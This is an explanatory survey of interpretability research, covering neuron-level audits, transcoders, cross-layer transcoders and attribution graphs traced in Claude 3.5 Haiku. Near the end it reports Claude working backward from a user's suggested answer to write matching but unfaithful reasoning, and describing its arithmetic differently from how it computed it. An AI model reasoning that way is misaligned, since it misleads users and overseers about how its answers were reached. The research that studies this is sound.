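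The 1.7% figure comes from the first large attempt to explain neurons automatically, which Cammarata started at OpenAI. GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of other texts, and a score measured how closely the estimates matched the real activations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons had explanations that accounted for more than half the variance in their activations.

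A neuron with one clear function can fail that test. Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 on "Titanic". On 100 other tokens, it is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, with no describable pattern. The best simple explanation predicts 11 for "Titanic" and 1 for everything else. This explains 49.8% of the variance, just short of the 2023 standard. An audit that concentrates on strong activations would still classify the neuron as having one main function.

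| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Cammarata, Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| Standard | Explanation predicts over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job, with related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

Most of the rise occurs within GPT-2 XL, so it can't be due to newer models being cleaner. Sampling error can't explain it either, since it is about four percentage points for 500 neurons. Someone would have to score the new explanations with the 2023 test to separate the effect of better explanations from that of a different standard.

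### The companion paper's tests

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published their paper on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. The model has 35 billion parameters, so the main results do not test the claim about trillion-parameter models.

To test sparsity, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these blocks each time the model ran. The loss increased by 2.9%, and they call the effect on the model's abilities modest. But OpenAI found with GPT-4 that a small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute, so the percentage alone is not very reassuring. The result does support concentrating on strong activations. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its range.

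Tigges and colleagues tested whether neurons have short descriptions by examining what they do in the network as well as the texts that activate them. They traced which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later ones it affects, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also analysed random directions as a control, because if these were equally easy to describe, neurons would not be special.

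For the test of predictability, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description. Tigges and colleagues then used the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model decided whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put these estimates in place of the real ones. This recovered 73% of the damage that removing the neuron causes, measured against the most that any such replacement could recover.
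- A model wrote new text to activate the neuron, and got stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest. EleutherAI, a research group that has used both methods on SAE features, says that judging whole passages is easier than predicting every token. Comparing against random text also makes the test easier. A judge who wrongly believed that the Colorado neuron responded to American states in general would still do well on random text, but would fail on a passage about Utah. Accuracy of 95% can also produce many false alarms. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of the others, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for each correct detection.

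The second test is more convincing because it measures the effect on the model, and a description that only sounded right would not repair the damage. However, the test covers only strong activations and examines one neuron at a time.

Researchers outside Goodfire have provided some support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first released in January 2026, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. This removes one argument for training an SAE, but a short list of active neurons is useful only if someone can understand each one.

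### Objections from Nanda, Potts and Hilton

Some of the strongest objections came from people who had also criticised SAEs. Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports, and thought that several of the essay's single-meaning neurons still looked polysemantic. He also worried, in the Hindustan Times, that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. Most of GPT-2 XL's roughly 47 billion pairs of neurons presumably do nothing interesting together, but descriptions of single neurons don't show which pairs do.

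Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the researchers behind AxBench, said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He has also criticized the alternative, complaining in his earlier commentary, *Methodological disaster zone*, that training SAEs is more art than science. Potts commented on the essay before its companion paper appeared, and "hunch" is a less fair description of the two together.

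Newsroom America also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's computation. He thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. His figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because the two experts are counting different things. Someone could name the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how the model writes a proof or decides to refuse a request.

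Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the findings were not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also argues in his essay that neurons should get easier to understand as more of them are explained, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons connected to it. This could be true, but only if the first explanations are right. The audit and the companion paper both come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result, so independent replications would be very useful.

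### What would separate the two views

Counting how many poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) represent a single feature can't show whether neurons mix unrelated features. In the toy model of superposition, a single number stored two unrelated features, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. This was the simplest form of superposition, even though each pole represented only one feature. A better test is whether the two poles of a neuron represent related features, such as V shapes and round shapes, more often than poles paired at random from different neurons.

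A clever person may also be able to find a common theme in almost anything. To test this, one could mix the strongest examples from two different neurons and ask the same AI agents to describe them as if they came from one. The 90% estimate would be much less credible if the agents often found a convincing theme, while Cammarata's explanations would deserve more trust if they usually failed.

Removing the weak activations could settle more of the dispute. If neurons can be read directly, a model should keep its rare knowledge and its ability to solve hard problems when researchers leave only the strong, describable activations. The opposing view would gain support if those abilities disappeared and researchers found them in patterns spread over many weakly active neurons. Researchers would also need to show that later layers use these patterns, which Cammarata says nobody did for the car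 feature hidden among dog neurons.

Both views could also be wrong. A network might keep its concepts at right angles, with no superposition, but not line them up with its neurons. If one concept raises two neurons together and another raises the first while lowering the second, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that SAEs fail to eliminate polysemanticity because networks also encode how features combine, which a list of separate features leaves out.

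Above all, researchers should test neurons on the tasks on which SAEs failed: detecting concepts in unfamiliar languages, steering a model as well as a prompt does, or finding something that a linear probe misses. SAE features also looked convincing when researchers mainly judged their descriptions. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, not on the leading deployed system at the time, OpenAI's o1.

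## How attribution graphs are built and checked

Even a perfect list of the features active on a prompt would not explain how earlier features produce later ones. Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP block and a feature for academic citations after it. The block contains thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, and a typical SAE feature combines many of them.

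Even for a single neuron, the strength of the link between an input and the neuron can depend on the rest of the prompt. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and turns negative results into zero. One input is 1 if the text contains a Polish surname and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 if the text contains an opening bracket and 0 otherwise. In a text with a bracket, removing the surname changes the neuron's output from 1 to 0. Without a bracket, the output is 0 with or without the surname.

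This limits what patching can reveal, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explained in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Patching on one prompt may show that the surname feature activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether Polish surnames have no effect in some prompts.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues avoided the neurons by training a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates what an MLP block does to its input. Unlike an SAE, it receives the block's input, x, and predicts the block's output:

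z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = |MLP(x) − predicted output|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

As in an SAE, each number in z is the strength of one feature, which has an encoder vector, e, and a decoder vector, d. The feature writes its decoder vector to the residual stream. A feature in a later layer reads the stream with its own encoder vector, so feature i contributes to feature j by the amount

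zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The strength zᵢ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights. Suppose dᵢ is (0.5, 0.1) and eⱼ is (0.6, −0.5), so their dot product is 0.25. Feature i then adds 1.0 to the input of feature j on a prompt where its strength is 4, and 0.5 on a prompt where its strength is 2. If an attention head carries the information from another position, the calculation also includes the attention weight and the head's OV matrix.

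With these connections, Dunefsky and colleagues could work out what a feature does without reading any text that activates it. They traced one feature in GPT-2 small back to earlier features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". They then checked the texts that activated it most strongly and found semicolons in citations. This is a better test than explaining a feature the researcher already understands, because a researcher who doesn't know the answer can't look only for connections that fit it.

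Transcoder features also seemed about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. At the same sparsity, replacing MLP outputs with transcoder outputs damaged predictions no more than replacing them with SAE reconstructions. The researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have favoured the transcoders. But *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) later found a similar advantage for skip transcoders, which add a linear shortcut from input to output.

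### The cross-layer transcoder

Ordinary transcoders produce long chains of features when several layers repeat the same work, because each layer needs its own features. To shorten these chains, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

In the equations below, x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the strengths of that layer's features, y(ℓ) is the real MLP output, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output.

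a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The prediction for layer 3, for example, adds up what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise

loss = Σ |ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)|² + λ Σ tanh(c × |dᵢ| × aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over features. The vector dᵢ joins all the decoder vectors of feature i into one, and the researchers choose the constants λ and c. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When the quantity in brackets is 3, the feature adds 0.995λ to the penalty, and doubling its strength adds almost nothing more. The penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features, without steadily pushing strong activations too low, as the simple SAE penalty does.

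Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model has MLP blocks in only 17 layers, so each of its CLT features has nine decoder vectors on average, compared with one in an ordinary transcoder. The researchers estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a leading Nvidia chip at the time. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version, using more text, would take an estimated 3,844 hours.

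### Two replacement models

The replacement model substitutes the CLT's predictions for every MLP output. Its attention heads work as usual, but errors can accumulate because earlier predictions distort the input to later layers.

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more accurate version, the local replacement model. They make two changes:

- At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. These error terms are constants, recorded when the original model runs on the prompt.
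- They freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at the values from the same run.

The local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. The error terms guarantee this match even for a useless CLT, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good. A poor CLT leaves large error terms, which nobody can interpret.

Freezing leaves the features' own activation functions as the only nonlinear steps, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. But it also prevents the method from explaining why attention heads attend where they do, even though it traces the information they move. This limitation causes some of the method's worst failures.

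### Calculating the links

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, active features, error terms and possible output tokens. The link from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's strength and w(s→t) is the sum over every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Some routes run straight along the residual stream, and others pass through the OV matrices of one or more heads, scaled by the frozen attention weights. A link is a direct effect only. If s also affects t through a third feature, the graph has separate links for that path.

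The main example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Suppose the graph includes a feature that promotes continuations starting with "DA". The table lists invented inputs to this feature.

| Source | Strength | Weight w | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature promoting "D" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Feature promoting "A" as the next letter | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
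| A feature that works against it | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.9 |

If the total exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature is active with a strength of 1.9. Researchers can test the table's predictions by multiplying the strength of the "D" feature by −1. Its link should change from 1.2 to −1.2, the total should fall to −0.5 and the "DA" feature should switch off.

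One graph for all prompts, made from the weights alone, would be more useful. Ameisen and colleagues tried this, but many of the strongest connections were interference weights between features that are never active together. They got more sensible connections by weighting each one by how often its two features are active together. But if one feature always prevents another from being active, the two are never active together, so the weighting hides an important connection.

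### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues replace each link with its absolute value and scale the links into each node so that they sum to one. This gives a matrix A of direct influence. Influence over paths of any length is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two links, A³ covers paths of three and so on. Suppose the output "DAG" gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from error terms, and the feature gets 70% of its input from tokens and 30% from error terms. The tokens' influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the error terms account for the remaining 0.58.

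That 0.42 is also the graph's replacement score, the share of influence that researchers can trace back to the prompt through features. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms. It counts these inputs even if an error term appears further back.

The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total. It then removes weak links between the remaining nodes. On another acronym prompt, the threshold had these effects:

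| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but increases the unexplained share from 13% to 30%. Nobody has a principled way to choose the pruning threshold, and Ameisen and colleagues called their own choice arbitrary.

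### Grouping features into supernodes

In the acronym graph, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three features have positive links to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore put them in one group, called a supernode.

Some grouping is unavoidable because CLT features are often very specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They grouped features by hand, using whichever similarity mattered for the explanation they had in mind, so two people could draw different diagrams from the same graph. They also tried automatic clustering, but it could not produce all the groups they needed.

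Language models may be able to do this work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. On 100 questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, 97 of the resulting graphs had a supernode for that step. By automated measures, the groups were as interpretable as groups made by people. The researchers already knew the intermediate step, though, and a model that also knows it may be biased toward finding it. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the interesting ones, which is closer to the real task but harder to score.

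### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

The simplified graph for the acronym has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the correct place. The letter features for "Digital" and "Analytics" feed into features that promote "DA", and all three paths lead to features that promote "DAG" and then to the output. Other features represent that the text is in an acronym and that it already contains the N, and these also raise the logit of "DAG".

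"National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues think it may mainly affect where heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

To test this account, they reversed the strength of every feature in one supernode at a time and ran the original model, with its attention still frozen. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" group, as the graph predicted.

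Suppressing a feature was almost certain to affect the next one along the path roughly as predicted, because the links and the experiment use the same model weights and frozen attention. The real test is whether the effect continues to later features and to the output. It did for the words, but suppressing the group that promotes "A", or the group that promotes "DA", had only a minor effect on the logit of "DAG". The "A" group contains a single feature, and the researchers had to multiply its strength by −5 to see a clear effect.

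The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change an output. They suspect this is because an experiment on a few features captures only part of the mechanism. These choices make a positive result easier to get, so such a result is better evidence for the graph's general outline than for the size of any link.

The "Analytics" features mostly affect the output through letter features in layer 13 and later, which leads to a more specific prediction. If researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed through those layers, the letter features can't pass the change on, so the effect should shrink, and it did.

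The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two parallel paths, one from the name to basketball and the other from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing either path greatly lowered the logit of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path. This suggests that the paths are separate, since suppressing the beginning of a single chain should weaken the rest.

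### How closely the replacement matches the model

The acronym is a hand-picked example, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks.

| Check | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model picks the same next token | 18-layer model, 10 million features, tokens the original predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | 50% |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 18-layer model, 88 active features per token on average | about 11.5% |
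| Normalised reconstruction error | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 235 active features per token on average | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another and the effect of removing it | 20 prompts | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity between the effects of a change in the two models | Local replacement model, one layer after the change | about 0.8 |

The 50% figure comes from a test that excluded tokens the original model got wrong and tokens it predicted easily. The two models would presumably agree more often on the easy tokens. The figure therefore doesn't show that the CLT reproduces half of everything the model does. The test also used no error terms to correct the CLT's mistakes, so one bad prediction early on could spoil the result.

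The correlation of 0.72 supports using the graphs to decide which features to study. In this test, the researchers removed each feature and measured how much later features changed. They compared only the sizes of the effects, because the influence measure ignores signs. A graph could therefore score well even if it sometimes showed activation between features as suppression, or the reverse.

For the last and most demanding check in the table, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects on later layers. A cosine similarity of 1 means two effects point in the same direction, and 0.8 means they are about 37 degrees apart. Agreement got much worse over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger CLTs, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, so better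 reconstruction doesn't necessarily make the mechanism more accurate.

### Cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared their CLTs with per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, and with the model's neurons. They made the neurons sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero. CLTs did best on interpretability, sparsity and reconstruction, and both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons.

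The CLT's main advantage was shorter explanations. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 links with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", the completeness scores were nearly equal, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. A longer path has more places where an error term can enter, so less of the influence can be traced back to the prompt. These are single examples, but the averages over 260 prompts also favoured CLTs.

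With the same number of features, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has many more parameters than a per-layer transcoder, so part of this comparison is unfair. When the researchers compared the two at equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. The researchers expected per-layer transcoders and even neurons to give useful results too.

Later work has gone back to using neurons. *ADAG* (2026), for example, builds attribution graphs from MLP neurons, then groups and describes the neurons automatically. This approach doesn't need a second network to imitate the MLP blocks, so there is no risk that the imitation works differently from the original.

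### Mechanistic faithfulness

A replacement model can give the same answers as the original model but compute them differently. Georg Lange, who studied this problem in CLTs, gives the example of two models that multiply perfectly. To multiply x by y, one might add up y copies of x, while the other uses the method taught in school. Testing their answers, even on unfamiliar numbers, would not tell them apart. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how far the replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original.

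A CLT has to match every layer's MLP output, not just the final answer, which rules out many false mechanisms. But it doesn't rule out all of them. Suppose a model works in two steps. The MLP block in layer 1 detects "Copenhagen" and writes a signal, and the block in layer 2 reads that signal and writes "Denmark". Two CLTs could reproduce both outputs exactly:

| | Faithful CLT | Shortcut CLT |
|---|---|---|
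| Layer 1 | One feature reads "Copenhagen" and writes the signal | One feature reads "Copenhagen" and writes both the signal and, in layer 2, "Denmark" |
| Layer 2 | One feature reads the signal and writes "Denmark" | No active feature |
| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| If researchers erase the signal after layer 1 | "Denmark" disappears | "Denmark" remains |

In the original model, "Denmark" would disappear. The shortcut CLT is wrong about the mechanism, but training selects for it because its reconstruction error is also zero and its sparsity penalty is lower. Only an intervention between the two steps reveals the difference.

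*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this in a small model of true-or-false logic whose real mechanism was known. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) turned a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour. Preliminary evidence also comes from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give very different explanations of the same output.

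Ameisen and colleagues had found a likely case themselves. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The CLT replaced them with features in layer 1. This can be a helpful simplification, because the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, and a model may have to keep amplifying a signal just to preserve it. Showing each of those repeated features adds little to a reader's understanding.

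But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The CLT graph omitted this. If the original model works that way, the CLT graph's errors go beyond repetition. CLTs are therefore least reliable for telling whether a model reached its answer in one step or several, which people often want to learn from them. Training encourages a CLT to skip intermediate steps, so finding one in its graph is fairly good evidence that the model took that step, but finding none is weak evidence that the model answered in one step.

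### Public tools

At first, only Anthropic could use the method on Claude, and outsiders had no ready-made software for other models. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library called circuit-tracer and a website, run by Neuronpedia, where anyone can make a graph without writing code.

The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) calculates, prunes and displays graphs and runs interventions, but users need pretrained transcoders. The paper lists available sets for Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Earlier public software for finding feature circuits had handled models of up to 2 billion parameters.

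Hanna and colleagues used it to repeat a result from Claude on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 44%, and the graph contained features for Texas. The researchers multiplied the strengths of these features by −4 and added the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland at ten times their original strength. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%, while "Austin" fell to 9%. This is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to find the capital. But as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, interventions this extreme don't show how much the model normally depends on that representation.

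Training a CLT remained difficult for most groups. A CLT needs activations from every layer, so the training data for a 1-billion-parameter model can take up 20 terabytes. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library that compresses the data to about 4 terabytes and splits the features among several chips. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

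Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their CLTs. These are higher than the scores in *Circuit Tracing*, but they come from different models and prompts. They also tried training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. Their library keeps attention frozen, as Anthropic's original method does, but Neuronpedia now offers another tool that also traces attention.

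### Replications on the greater-than task

The best way to check a method like this is to use it on a mechanism that researchers already understand. One such mechanism is how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research found MLP neurons that together lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

Dunefsky and colleagues had tested an ordinary transcoder on this task with all 100 possible starting years. The most important features in layer 10 responded to a range of starting years and promoted the years after it. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and many more neurons were needed to do as well. But the transcoder did not match the full model, and adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply because that feature promoted all years equally.

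Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the exercise with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of 589,824 features. The CLT matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time. The replication found features that promote larger numbers, without the original study's laborious experiments. One of these features also responded to a later date in Roman numerals.

Other features fit the known mechanism less well. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, so it worked more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones and also responded to the "and" in "pros and cons",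 so it may represent contrast in general.

Goodfire selected its features from the graph of a single prompt, while the earlier studies combined many prompts. The messier result could come from that choice or from the CLT, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Repeating it with features selected over all 100 starting years would show whether the narrow and contrary features still matter. For now, the replication supports using a CLT to find relevant features quickly, but not treating the resulting graph as a complete description of the mechanism.

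In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The leading deployed system at the time was Google's newly released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

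## What attribution graphs found, and where they fail

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, handled particular prompts. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They tested each case by changing features in Claude itself.

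### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised that link, or it might identify the state first and then its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features then raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, a direct link from Dallas to "Austin".

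*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that multiplying the Dallas features by −2 switched off the Texas features but left the features that promote capitals active. Claude's most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are state capitals but not the correct one.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with features taken from similar prompts about other cities.

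| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

Some of the replacements from outside the United States had to be stronger to work. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain any of these answers, so Claude evidently can look up a capital from an internal representation of the place. The experiment doesn't measure how much the memorised link contributes to Claude's answer when nothing is replaced.

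### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Claude completed a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features at the line break, before the second line had begun. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Claude to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the last word, because a language model produces one token at a time.

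The "rabbit" features also affected words in the middle of the line. They activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Steering towards another ending worked only at the line break.

They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "rabbit" features it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The 70% figure may be slightly too high, since one of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

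Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Claude may not have planned words in the others, or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have had no feature for the planned word.

### Two paths to 95

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" has several parallel paths, which fall into two main groups. One group combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other combines a last digit of 6 with a last digit of 9 to get a sum that ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

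The last-digit path uses what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, each of which responds to one combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They explain that a model needs this intermediate step because a feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single feature detected a sum of 5 directly, so that it was active for both 1+4 and 2+3. The feature's totals for 1+3 and 2+4 use the same four inputs, so they add up to the same amount, and at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. The feature would then also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

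To test the paths, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, and Claude confidently answered 98. The rough-size path had preserved the tens digit, and the last digit matched that of 9 plus 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but Claude answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that the paths are separate more strongly than it supports any exact account of how they combine.

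The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active when Claude had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Arithmetic features are unusually easy to check, because researchers can plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled many of these features when they looked only at example texts. For instance, they thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. No similar plot exists for features related to refusal, so mistakes there are harder to catch.

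### Claude's explanation of its arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the method taught in school, which differs from the traced computation mainly in how it finds the tens digit.

| | Claude's explanation | The attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Adds 6 and 9 to get 15 | Looks up 6 and 9 to get a sum ending in 5 |
| Tens digit | Carries the 1 and adds 3, 5 and 1 | Estimates that the sum is near 92 |

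They computed a graph for this conversation too and found the same kinds of addition features. They explain the mismatch by saying that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do it by a different process. The graph leaves out part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out that the model carries a 1 in a part the graph doesn't show.

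A more troubling mismatch occurred when Claude was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. Its written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph indicates that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, Claude's reasoning changed to match. On a problem it could solve, involving the square root of 0.64, it gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested. This comparison is good evidence even without the graph, since it uses only Claude's inputs and outputs.

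### Declining to answer about an unknown name

Michael Batkin is an invented person. When a user asked which sport he plays, Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. Without the chat format, Claude completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

The graph suggests that Claude declines to answer by default in a chat. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names activate them further. For a question about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, which lets Claude answer "Basketball".

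On the Batkin question, Claude normally gave the first word of a refusal a probability of 99.7%. When the researchers strongly activated the "known answer" features, that probability fell to 9% and "Chess" became the most likely answer. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was expected to cause a refusal, but even at twenty times the reference strength, "Basketball" still had a probability of 99%. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

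The same circuit may explain one real hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because Claude recognised his name, even though it could not reliably name his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude declined to answer. One example can't show what share of hallucinations arises this way.

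### What selected cases can prove

Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as "existence proofs". The couplet alone is enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can prepare a rhyme in advance, but not how often Claude plans, or whether it plans a legal argument or a computer program in the same way.

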